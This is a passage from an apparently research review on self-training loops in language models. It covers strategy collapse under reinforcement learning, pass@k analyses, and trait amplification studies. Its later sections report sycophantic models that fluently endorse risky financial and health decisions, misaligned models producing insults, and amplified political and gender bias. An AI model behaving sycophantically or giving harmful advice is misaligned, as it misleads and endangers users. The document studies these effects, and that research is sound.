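Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions held, and Mistral-7B produced similar results. The evidence is most convincing for the prediction about regularity, the only one tested in all three languages. The model replaced rare irregular forms first. It wrote "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, but still used "went" in 94% of suitable contexts in the tenth. Dowman and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

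The result for word frequencies does not clearly support the prediction. The exponent describes how quickly frequency falls from the most common word to the less common ones, so a lower exponent by itself suggests that the text uses words more evenly.

Guo and colleagues consider the rise and fall in the fourth row their most important result, because ordinary model collapse would cause only a decline. The score measures whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. In theory, learners first favour simple, systematic patterns, but if they don't need to communicate, they keep simplifying until useful distinctions disappear. To test this, the researchers kept the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most useful for tasks such as answering questions. The score was still 0.48 in the tenth generation, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. This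 is good evidence that selection can counteract the learner's pull. The initial rise is weaker evidence because it was small. In a second experiment, which started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33.

The two starting texts led to similar final scores, 0.31 and 0.33, which suggests that the learner mattered more than the data. The loop may not have reached its end point, because English regularity was still rising by more than 0.02 per generation between the seventh and tenth generations. The researchers give two estimates of when the loop would settle, around generation 17 and between generations 25 and 30.

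Their results also fit poorly with the idea that each model samples from a posterior whose prior is the base model. The base model wrote the first generation's text, which had a regularity score of 0.64. If the prior were simply what the base model tends to write, a chain of samplers would have stayed near that score. Instead, the score rose to 0.87. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 explains part of the rise, but the score still reached 0.81 at a temperature of 1. Fine-tuning apparently favoured regular forms more than the base model did, either because the models behaved more like maximisers or because they learned regular patterns more easily.

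### Do trained networks behave like Bayesian learners?

Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, as a search for the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Under that interpretation, a trained network is a maximiser over weights, but it can still copy a mixture of behaviours because each hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights, which specifies a probability for every response. If 55% of the training examples are cases of giving in, a network with the best setting gives in about 55% of the time. The two-hypothesis chain jumps to 95% because each of its learners must choose one hypothesis and cannot represent a mixture of the two.

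Guo and colleagues do not establish when fine-tuning resembles sampling from a posterior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, describe neural networks as still far from ideal Bayesian learners and warn that ignoring the difference can lead to model collapse. They avoided training and instead ran chains of prompts. In each round, GPT-4 made a prediction from the data in its prompt, and a simple formula turned that prediction into the next round's data.

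In one test, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. That estimate then set the probability of heads for the next ten flips. Chains of these rounds started at 30%, 50% or 70%, and after 12 rounds most estimates were close to 0% or 100%. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this pattern as GPT-4's prior, which resembles the one found in people. However, drift would have much the same effect. If GPT-4 had repeated the observed frequency each time, 12 rounds of ten flips would have removed about 72% of the variety.

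Their test of cause and effect is stronger. Chains with four different starting points settled within about eight rounds, and the resulting prior modestly improved predictions of GPT-4's answers to separate questions. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlation with GPT-4's answers rose from 0.72 with a uniform prior to 0.79, but the typical error was slightly larger.

Networks that do change their weights can also amplify a bias in a chain. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". They more easily learned monotone quantifiers such as "at least three", which remain true when more objects fit the description, unlike "an even number of". The chains started from random meanings and came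 to produce monotone ones. Similarly, in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020), fresh networks in each generation developed languages that built messages from reusable parts. The networks also had to use their language to identify objects, but that task only removed ambiguous messages, so the preference for reusable parts came from learning.

These networks started each generation untrained, whereas a language model already has many habits from earlier training. Ze Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2 drifted steadily towards right-leaning text when it trained on its own outputs. The drift continued even when they used methods that limited model collapse, and different sets of neurons were associated with the drift and the collapse. This suggests that a model trained on its own outputs can keep its variety and still drift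 towards a bias it has already learned.

A developer could measure such a bias by running many restarted loops from opposite starting points. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) ran this kind of experiment with people, asking each participant to learn the relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. According to Guo and colleagues, the chains arrived at a straight, rising line within four generations, whatever relationship they had started with. For sycophancy, half of the loops could start with data in which the model gives in 90% of the time, and the other half with data in which it does so 10% of the time. Under plain copying, the two group averages would stay at 90% and 10%, however much individual loops drifted. If the averages converged, the rate of giving in at which they met would show what the learner favours.

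## Reasoning styles: how one comes to dominate and whether the others survive

Few developers publish their language models' pretraining data, so researchers usually cannot tell why a model favours one way of reasoning over another. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training their own models from scratch, each on a known mixture of solution formats. They then applied reinforcement learning and counted how often each format appeared.

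The models had 150 million or one billion parameters. Their training data included general mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions, in formats that a program can distinguish. TinyGSM contains short Python functions, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and rewarded correct final answers, whatever the solution's format.

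### How one format takes over

The main runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with a learned estimate of what the model would normally earn. The small models typically switched to a single format before they had gone through the training questions once, and their accuracy rose fastest during the switch. These four runs show how the winner varied:

| Parameters | Worked solutions in the training data | Before reinforcement learning | Winning format |
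|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Python functions most accurate | Python functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM once, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | Tagged code 62%, Python functions 28% | Python functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM once, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | Similar shares, Python functions more accurate | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose least common, Python functions more accurate | Prose |

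When the data contained OpenMathInstruct1 four times, Python functions, which began at 28%, overtook tagged code, which began at 62%. Higher accuracy could explain this, but only if the advantage lasts. If Python functions were right 30% of the time and tagged code 20%, keeping only the correct answers would raise Python functions from 31% to 40% of the two formats' combined total. Every remaining answer would then earn the same reward, so selection would stop with Python functions still in the minority.

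In practice a model keeps making mistakes in both formats, so the more accurate one keeps receiving more reward. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats each strategy in this case as a habit that the model applies to all questions, with a fixed average success rate f. This rate plays the same role as the fixed reward in the loop where users pick their favourites. An amount of training τ multiplies each strategy's share by e^(τf), and the shares are then rescaled to sum to 1. With success rates of 30% for Python functions and 20% for the other format, the share of Python functions would rise from 31% to 55% at τ = 10 and to 98.5% at τ = 50.

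This formula fails for the mixture that contained OpenMathInstruct1 eight times. Python functions again started out more accurate, yet tagged code took over and the model's overall accuracy fell. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because GRPO produced the same winner from each of these two mixtures. The formula also fails for the larger model, in which prose won after starting in last place. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers in prose, while a small one depends on simpler code. That might explain the effect of size, but not why a small model converged on a format that made it less accurate.

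Training also standardised details within the dominant format. One model had used two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its Python functions but ended up using only one, although the choice has no effect on the answer. Like the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked, such details may spread because they happen to accompany correct answers.

With PPO, the small model trained on all three sets kept some prose answers when the researchers raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. Its pass@1 was about the same, and it avoided a slight late fall in pass@64. With GRPO, the same increase did not stop Python functions from dominating.

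Expert iteration changed the mixture much less, making Python functions only modestly more common. In each of three rounds, the latest model wrote 64 solutions per question, and the researchers removed duplicates and wrong answers before fine-tuning the original model on the rest. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller change to restarting from the original model each round, which fits the pull towards that model's habits described earlier. Removing duplicates may also have contributed, since a format that often produces identical text loses more of its examples. Expert iteration was also less accurate, with one model reaching 60% on GSM8K with PPO but staying below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

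### When each strategy suits different problems

Reinforcement learning can leave a model with more than one strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve artificial arithmetic problems in two ways, by reasoning forward from the starting number or backward from the result. Some problems gave the starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Either strategy could in principle solve both kinds of problem, but reasoning from the known number was much easier.

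The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, another on backward solutions, and a third on a random mixture. They then trained each version with GRPO on longer problems. These are the percentages of longer problems that each version solved on the first attempt:

| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, start known | After GRPO, result known |
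|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

The version exposed to both strategies learned within about 40 updates to match the strategy to the problem. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems had a known start, the share of forward reasoning settled close to the same percentage. Someone who looked only at this overall share could mistake a rise to 90% for a general preference for forward reasoning.

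On each kind of problem, though, one strategy displaced the other. Both strategies survived overall because the training set contained both kinds of problem. This probably explains why the result differs from that of *Echo Chamber*, where all the questions were school word problems and a single format could work for nearly all of them.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also distinguish between choosing a strategy and getting better at using it. When they trained the mixed version on problems no longer than those it had already seen, its score on longer problems rose only to 60.0%, mostly because it chose better strategies. Practice on longer problems produced the rest of the gain. They saw no new strategies appear. In a related test, reinforcement learning extended chains of two linked problems to chains of three to five, but only if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains.

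### Strategies that the starting model did not show

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a different result with a task in which they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch on rules that replace one string of letters with another. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens. Many problems were too long to solve within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

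At first the model became more reliable at applying single rules. After about 5,000 updates, it increasingly combined several rules into one step, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps overtook single rules around update 12,500. The original training data contained no combined steps, and by the end the model was mostly reusing ones it had already found.

The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. With no success in about 33,000 attempts, its average success rate was probably below one in 10,000, though not necessarily zero. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some of them within 16 attempts.

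These problems were harder than any in the reinforcement learning data, so the new strategy can't have come from rewards for solving them. About 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve with single rules, and the starting model sometimes solved those. It could earn rewards on these easier problems and apply what it learned to harder ones. Combined steps appeared reliably only if the model's original training had included long runs of successive reductions. The same number of isolated reductions was not enough.

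Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. They explain that GRPO favours features that are more common in successes than in failures, whereas rejection fine-tuning copies everything in a successful attempt, including its mistakes. This explains less than they suggest, because copying only the successes can also make invalid steps less common. It does so if, for example, half of the successes and three quarters of the failures contain one. Both methods then change the frequency of invalid steps in the same direction, so the explanation must lie in how strongly or how persistently they do so.

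A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Before training, the model rarely solved circuits that were too long to solve using only single steps, even in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and every success used a valid combined step. It also correctly applied, in seven of nine circuits, one combination that the training had never demonstrated or required.

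The two studies from 2026 disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that reinforcement learning builds on what earlier training provides. However, the token limit in the arithmetic task didn't push the model to find shorter solutions, while in the rewriting task the model needed shorter solutions to solve harder problems at all.

### More correct answers, fewer solvable problems

Abdulsalam and colleagues were answering a claim by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that current reinforcement learning methods make a model's existing solutions more frequent without making new problems solvable. Yue and Chen's team relied mainly on pass@k with a large k, which counts a problem as solved even if the model rarely solves it.

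Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead of the trained version with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

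The two measures can move in opposite directions because they weight problems differently. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 90% on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The losses under self-distillation with a hint followed the same pattern.

Lucky guesses could inflate an original model's score at large k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers have less evidence that the original models were already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning, because they measured this on only two competition problems. By contrast, a model that had learned from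 a stronger teacher's solutions beat its original at every k.

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2025) reports a related pattern in repeated self-training. The experiments ran for up to five rounds on three models, using fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or the two in alternation. With the alternating method, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 62% to 73%, but its answers, both correct and incorrect, became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used. Wu and colleagues call such a combination of rising accuracy and declining broader abilities self-improvement reversal.

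When allowed up to 64 samples, the first-round model also solved nearly all the problems that later models solved and it had failed with greedy decoding. On the multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, guessing alone could produce this result, but on mathematics and code it is good evidence that the loop mainly made existing solutions more likely. The researchers did not run the comparison in reverse, so it does not show how many other problems the later models had lost the ability to solve.

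Liu's model of shared strategies shows how rewarding correct answers can make a model less likely to solve some problems. Suppose strategy A solves 60% of problems, strategy B solves the other 40%, and neither works on the other's problems. If the model uses each half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%. Using A 90% of the time raises pass@1 to 58% but lowers pass@4 to 74%. Liu proves more generally that if each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any change in the mixture that raises pass@1 lowers the model's chance of solving at least one problem.

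The theorem assumes that the model uses the same mixture on every problem. Liu also shows that if each problem had its own mixture, full training would never lower any problem's success rate. The mixed version in *Select and Improve* came close to this by learning which strategy each problem needed. The theorem also keeps each strategy's success rate fixed and allows no new strategies. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can only move along the existing frontier follows from these assumptions. In the experiments with combined steps, a model did something that the theorem leaves out.

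Other evidence suggests the result depends on the model and the training. Zhao and colleagues trained their larger models only on school mathematics, and pass@64 on competition problems rose. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *ProRL*, which reports that much longer reinforcement learning made some previously unreachable problems solvable. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

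### Rare, never sampled or lost

When a strategy disappears from a model's answers, it may only have become rare. If the model still uses it once in 500 attempts, enough sampling will find it, and a reward that favours it can make it common again. A rarer strategy may never appear during training, and so never be rewarded directly, even though the model could still produce it. The weights may also have changed so much that the model cannot complete the strategy even when given its first steps. Pass@k cannot distinguish an unsampled strategy from a lost one, because both score zero.

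Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often training misses rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92.3% of the time. At 0.2% the figure is 98.4%, and even at 10% it is 43%. At a 1% success rate, ten passes through the training data would still produce no correct answer for about 45% of problems.

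GRPO makes almost no update when every answer in a group is wrong, just as it makes almost none when a vote is unanimous. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, so a rare correct answer may become rarer before training ever rewards it. Zhou expects most losses to fall on problems that the original model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time.

To reduce these losses, Zhou samples eight answers from the original model for each problem. If none is correct, training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem instead of applying the usual reward. Across three training runs, this gave better results than ordinary GRPO, both on pass@1 and with many attempts. The method can preserve rare solutions but is not designed to discover them.

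A model needs outside help to learn from problems it never answers correctly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that some outside structure must first make the reward informative. In the rewriting experiment, the easier problems provided that structure by giving the model something to learn before it trained on the harder ones.

### Testing whether an abandoned route still works

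Supplying the first step of a strategy can show whether the strategy has gone from the model's weights, which sampling alone cannot show. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution. The researchers grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is the probability of starting that way multiplied by the probability of finishing correctly from there.

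They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and measured how many of the valid solutions turned up in 320 attempts per puzzle:

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 updates | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 275 updates | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Variety first grew and then shrank. The original model rarely wrote its answers in the required form, and learning to do so made more of its solutions count. After 275 updates, the trained model was still ahead of the original at pass@256, but it had lost variety since the 50th update. A developer who compared only the first and last models would have missed this loss.

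The model used 28 openings successfully at the 50th update but used none of them successfully in 320 attempts at the 275th. When Zhou and Li supplied those openings, the later model produced a valid solution of that kind in 53% of attempts, compared with 48% for the earlier model. Training had almost stopped the model from choosing these openings, but it could still complete solutions from them about as well as before.

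The loss seemed more complete for 33 puzzles that the model had solved earlier but later could not solve, even with 2,048 attempts at each. When the researchers inserted a workable opening into these failed attempts, the model found a valid solution 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% expected from the number of possible paths. At least some of these solutions were therefore still within the model's ability.

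*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about arithmetic errors. It attributes the gains from reinforcement learning to changes in the model's outputs, not in its internal representations of those errors.

The same test could be useful for the model at 0.55. If a loop had made it give in every time, a developer could supply the first words of a disagreement and see whether an accurate correction followed. If one did, the model would still be able to hold firm but would no longer start to disagree without a prompt.

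Longer tasks leave more room for errors after the opening. Zhou and Li had a trained model continue from first calculations that the original model had used but the trained one had not. It finished correctly from 85.0% of them on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. These rates are high, but in further puzzle experiments, performance after the opening became less consistent as the remaining reasoning grew longer.

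### Can a displaced style return?

A user cannot normally supply the first step of a strategy they do not know, so Zhou and Li also tried simpler ways to recover variety. They applied each one to the Countdown model after 275 updates and took 64 samples per puzzle:

| Change | pass@1 | Valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
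| Blend some later layers with their weights from the 50th update | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Take half the samples from the model at the 50th update | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Asking for a different method had a small effect that may have been chance. The model had three billion parameters and was trained on one kind of puzzle, and a larger model that follows instructions better might respond more. Raising the temperature helped a little but lost some accuracy. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the original when both were given many attempts at each problem.

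Returning to older weights worked better. Blending them into the later layers recovered some abandoned solutions without a measurable loss of accuracy. Sampling from the older model recovered more but lost much of the gain in pass@1. Both methods require a copy of the model saved before the variety disappeared, so a developer who kept only the latest model could not use them.

Fine-tuning can preserve variety if the examples contain it. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with one, two, four or eight different solutions each. The share of valid solutions the model found rose steadily from 47.1% with one example solution per puzzle to 76.6% with eight. A version trained with GRPO found 26.8%, although its first-attempt accuracy was 42.9%, against 33.3% for the fine-tuned model used for comparison. The experiment supports fine-tuning as a way to prevent the loss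 of variety. It does not test whether fine-tuning can restore variety, because the fine-tuned models had not already lost theirs to reinforcement learning.

Some models also keep their variety during reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 went through fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% after fine-tuning to 61.3% after reinforcement learning, and its pass@64 rose from 78.1% to 82.8%. The entropy of its first calculation hardly changed. In a Qwen model that had gone straight from its original training to reinforcement learning, the same entropy fell by 30% and pass@64 stayed at about 76%. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that the earlier stages preserved OLMo 3's variety.

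## Tests on sycophancy, misalignment and other traits

Sycophancy is harder to measure than the formats a model uses to solve mathematics problems, which a program can count. It comes in degrees and can appear in almost any conversation, so researchers usually have another model score it. Roe and colleagues did this for seven traits and three kinds of training, in the broadest test so far of whether models become more extreme when they train on their own outputs.

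The traits were sycophancy, misalignment (in the form of harmful advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone that the researchers call "bliss", and pessimism about shares in the chip maker NVIDIA. For each experiment, the researchers first trained what they call a seed model on a small set of examples that another language model had written to display one trait. They then trained each later model on the outputs of the one before it. After each round, GPT-4o-mini scored the model's answers to 12 questions chosen for the trait, giving separate scores from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

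Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later is at least 15 points above the seed model's. This threshold excludes most of the noise in the judge's scores, but it also means that a run can never qualify if its seed model already scores above 85. A run can also qualify because of a jump in a single late round, even if the score then falls back. The score combines how often a trait appears with how strongly the model expresses it, so a 15-point rise does not correspond exactly to a rise from 55% to 70% in how often the model gives in.

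### Copying an implanted trait

In the main fine-tuning experiments, each round retrained the original model on the previous model's answers to requests for personal advice. Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. But superstitious optimism grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples instead of 24, it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

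Larger datasets made the outcome steadier. When the models trained on 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss scores barely changed, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Because a restarted loop pulls each model back toward the original, a trait that survives 20 rounds must have passed almost completely from each model to the next.

The researchers also trained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on free-form documents, to imitate models that learn from web text written by earlier models. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait: five with bliss, five with pessimism about NVIDIA and two with misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each round used 30 documents but held steady or faded with 50.

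Drift could explain much of this pattern. Suppose a trait is either present or absent in each answer, starts at a frequency of 55%, and is copied by each model at exactly its frequency in the 30 training answers. By the fourth round, the standard deviation across runs is about 18 percentage points, and the trait has risen by at least 15 points in roughly one run in five. With 250 answers per round, it rises that much in fewer than one run in a hundred. Drift would also produce about as many large falls as rises, and the pull of the original model would add more falls.

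To find out how often chance was responsible, the researchers repeated some of the fine-tuning runs with new random numbers for sampling and training. In half of the repeats they kept the same seed model, and in the other half they trained a new one:

| Trait | Amplified with the same seed model | Amplified with a new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
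| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restarted loop | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued loop | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification is brittle. That fits most of the traits, which grew in only 7 of 110 repeats even with the same seed model. But hopelessness grew in 36 of 60 such repeats, which is too often for drift to be a likely explanation. The amplified models produced loops of repeated apologies, which may be easy for each new model to learn and exaggerate.

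The single success in 170 repeats with a new seed model is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. The seed model's hopelessness score was very sensitive to the number of seed examples, rising from above 5% with 14 examples to above 40% with 16 and above 80% with 18. In this sensitive range, a seed model trained with different random numbers often failed to acquire the trait at all, so the loop had nothing to amplify. The repeats mainly show that implanting a trait with so few examples is unreliable, not what would happen to a model that already had the trait.

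### Why continued preference training is different

The clearest amplification came from preference training with DPO. The seed model was trained to prefer 100 examples of the trait over the original model's answers. In each later round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original. This setup represents users who always prefer the newest version, although nobody compared the answers. Each round used 40 to 160 pairs and started from the previous round's weights.

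Superstitious optimism and bliss grew under most settings, and some runs reached extreme levels. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment only slightly. In the first rounds, scores were often close to the original model's, so the growth began from a difference the judge could hardly detect.

The choice of pairs explains how such a small difference can grow. Suppose the original model gives in with probability 0.55 and the latest model with probability 0.60. In 55% of the pairs where the two answers differ in behaviour, the preferred answer is the one that gives in. Once the latest model's probability reaches 0.90, that share rises to 88%, so the training pairs favour giving in more consistently as the model gives in more often.

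For two behaviours, minimising the DPO loss over such pairs gives

new log-odds = reference log-odds + (latest log-odds − original log-odds)/β.

In the continued loop, the latest model is also the reference. If training reached the optimum, each round would therefore multiply the model's distance from its original log-odds by 1 + 1/β.

The formula depends on how the model has changed, so its original tendency has no effect. If the latest and original models both give in 55% of the time, the pairs favour neither behaviour. If an earlier round made the model hold firm slightly more often by chance, the same loop would strengthen that change, and the model could end up holding firm almost every time.

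Restarting from the original model in each round removed nearly all of the amplification. The formula alone does not predict this, because the original model is the reference in a restarted loop, and training to the optimum would multiply the distance from the original log-odds by 1/β. Roe and colleagues tried values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, which give factors from 40 down to 2.5.

The likely reason is that each round was too short to come close to the optimum. Training used each pair only once, at a low learning rate. Suppose one round can add at most 0.5 to the log-odds of giving in. In a continued loop that pushes towards giving in, a model that starts by giving in 55% of the time can reach 67% after one round, 90% after four and 99% after nine. A restarted loop goes back to 55% before each round, so it never passes 67%.

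One exception supports this explanation. When the restarted loop used 600 pairs per round and a learning rate that did not decline, trait scores rose, but not after the second round. Restarting may therefore protect less when each round of training is longer or more intense. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of preference rounds that build on one another.

In one variant of the continued loop, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the original model, so each round extended the most recent change. Superstitious optimism still grew reliably.

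The researchers did not test sycophancy with preference training. They call it a natural candidate because users may reward agreeable answers. Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards favour agreement on a sizeable minority of prompts. Real preferences would still be less uniform than those in this experiment, where the newest model's answer was preferred in every pair.

### The cost in coherence

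In the fine-tuning and document experiments, higher trait scores usually came with less coherent text. One superstitious model ended up writing little except luck-related emojis, and the judge still gave it close to the maximum score for the trait. Some hopeless models repeated the user's question, and a misaligned document model produced short, repetitive insults. Part of the measured amplification therefore comes from text that barely answers the question.

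Roe and colleagues see this trade-off as a natural deterrent, because a model that becomes incoherent is less likely to spread its trait unnoticed. The deterrent was weaker for sycophancy. The amplified models repeated stock phrases of praise, but they remained fluent while endorsing risky decisions about money and health. A developer who checked only for incoherent text could miss the sycophancy.

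Continued preference training also avoided much of the damage. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The branching factor, roughly the number of plausible choices for each next token, rose along with superstitious optimism, so the models were not simply repeating one response. It dropped sharply only in three runs with small β and many pairs, and coherence also collapsed in those runs.

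These experiments used small datasets, one judge and 12 questions per trait, and covered two model families with up to 70 billion parameters. None of the loops kept only the most likely answers or the best of n samples, which are among the most direct ways to strengthen an existing tendency. In many runs, the traits had also been added recently with a few dozen examples, whereas a released model's sycophancy comes from much more varied training. An implanted trait might fade more easily than one that many parts of the original training support.

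### Political slant in GPT-2

Ze Wang and colleagues studied a political lean that GPT-2 already had. They fine-tuned the model on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. The model then generated a continuation of each 64-token block of the articles, and these continuations became the training data for the next round. They ran this loop for ten rounds and used a classifier to label the slant of each generated article.

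The share of right-leaning articles rose from 46.8% to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round, whereas a model with no lean would have produced a third of each kind. This was a continued loop, but the main runs generated text deterministically, which favours the likelier phrases in every round rather than copying the model's probabilities. The rise is therefore better evidence about selection by likelihood than about plain copying.

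The same is true of the simulation that the researchers used to show that bias can grow without sampling error. In each round, they drew 100,000 numbers from a curve, weighted each number by its density under that curve, and fitted a new curve to the weighted numbers. Numbers with a high density appeared more often and counted for more, so each round squared the density. This is what likelihood sharpening does when β = 1. When the researchers removed the weights, the curve stayed where it was, as expected from plain copying with a sample of that size.

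The researchers also tried to stop the slant from growing. Training for five times as long helped at first, but it made the text worse and the slant still grew in later rounds. Two other methods worked better. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the human articles in every round, 41.9% of the tenth round's articles leaned right. When they kept all the data from earlier rounds, 42.7% did.

Human text counteracts a model's political lean only if it does not share that lean. In a separate loop, the researchers started with only centrist articles and again kept 10% of them in each round. The text remained coherent, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% over ten rounds. The retained articles were all centrist, so they could not counteract this shift.

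In the loop without human text, slant and incoherence grew together for a while. By the tenth round, much of the output was repeated phrases, and the classifier still gave one such article a 58% probability of leaning right, so the figures from the late rounds are hard to interpret. To find out whether both changes had the same cause, the researchers compared 66 versions of the model. Of its 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights that changed with the slant and 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the overlap of about 364 expected by chance, which supports the researchers' view that the two changes are largely separate.

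### Gender and professions

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked another existing bias through both restarted and continued loops in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote the biographies for each following round at a temperature of 0.9, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human biography or by writing a new one after seeing three human examples.

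To measure bias, they gave the model other human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the person's profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession they compared its accuracy for men and women. They then combined the 28 differences into one figure, the root mean square, which gives large differences more weight. These are the results in percentage points:

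| Training data and loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of human openings, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations of human openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies from examples, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| New biographies from examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
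| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

The last row is the most useful control. Repeated training on human biographies left the gap between 11 and 13 points, so the generated text probably caused the increase in the other rows. Training on the human text did lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 42.1% to 34.6%. A loss of knowledge therefore doesn't explain the wider gap in the other rows, because the model trained on human text had the same kind of loss without a wider gap.

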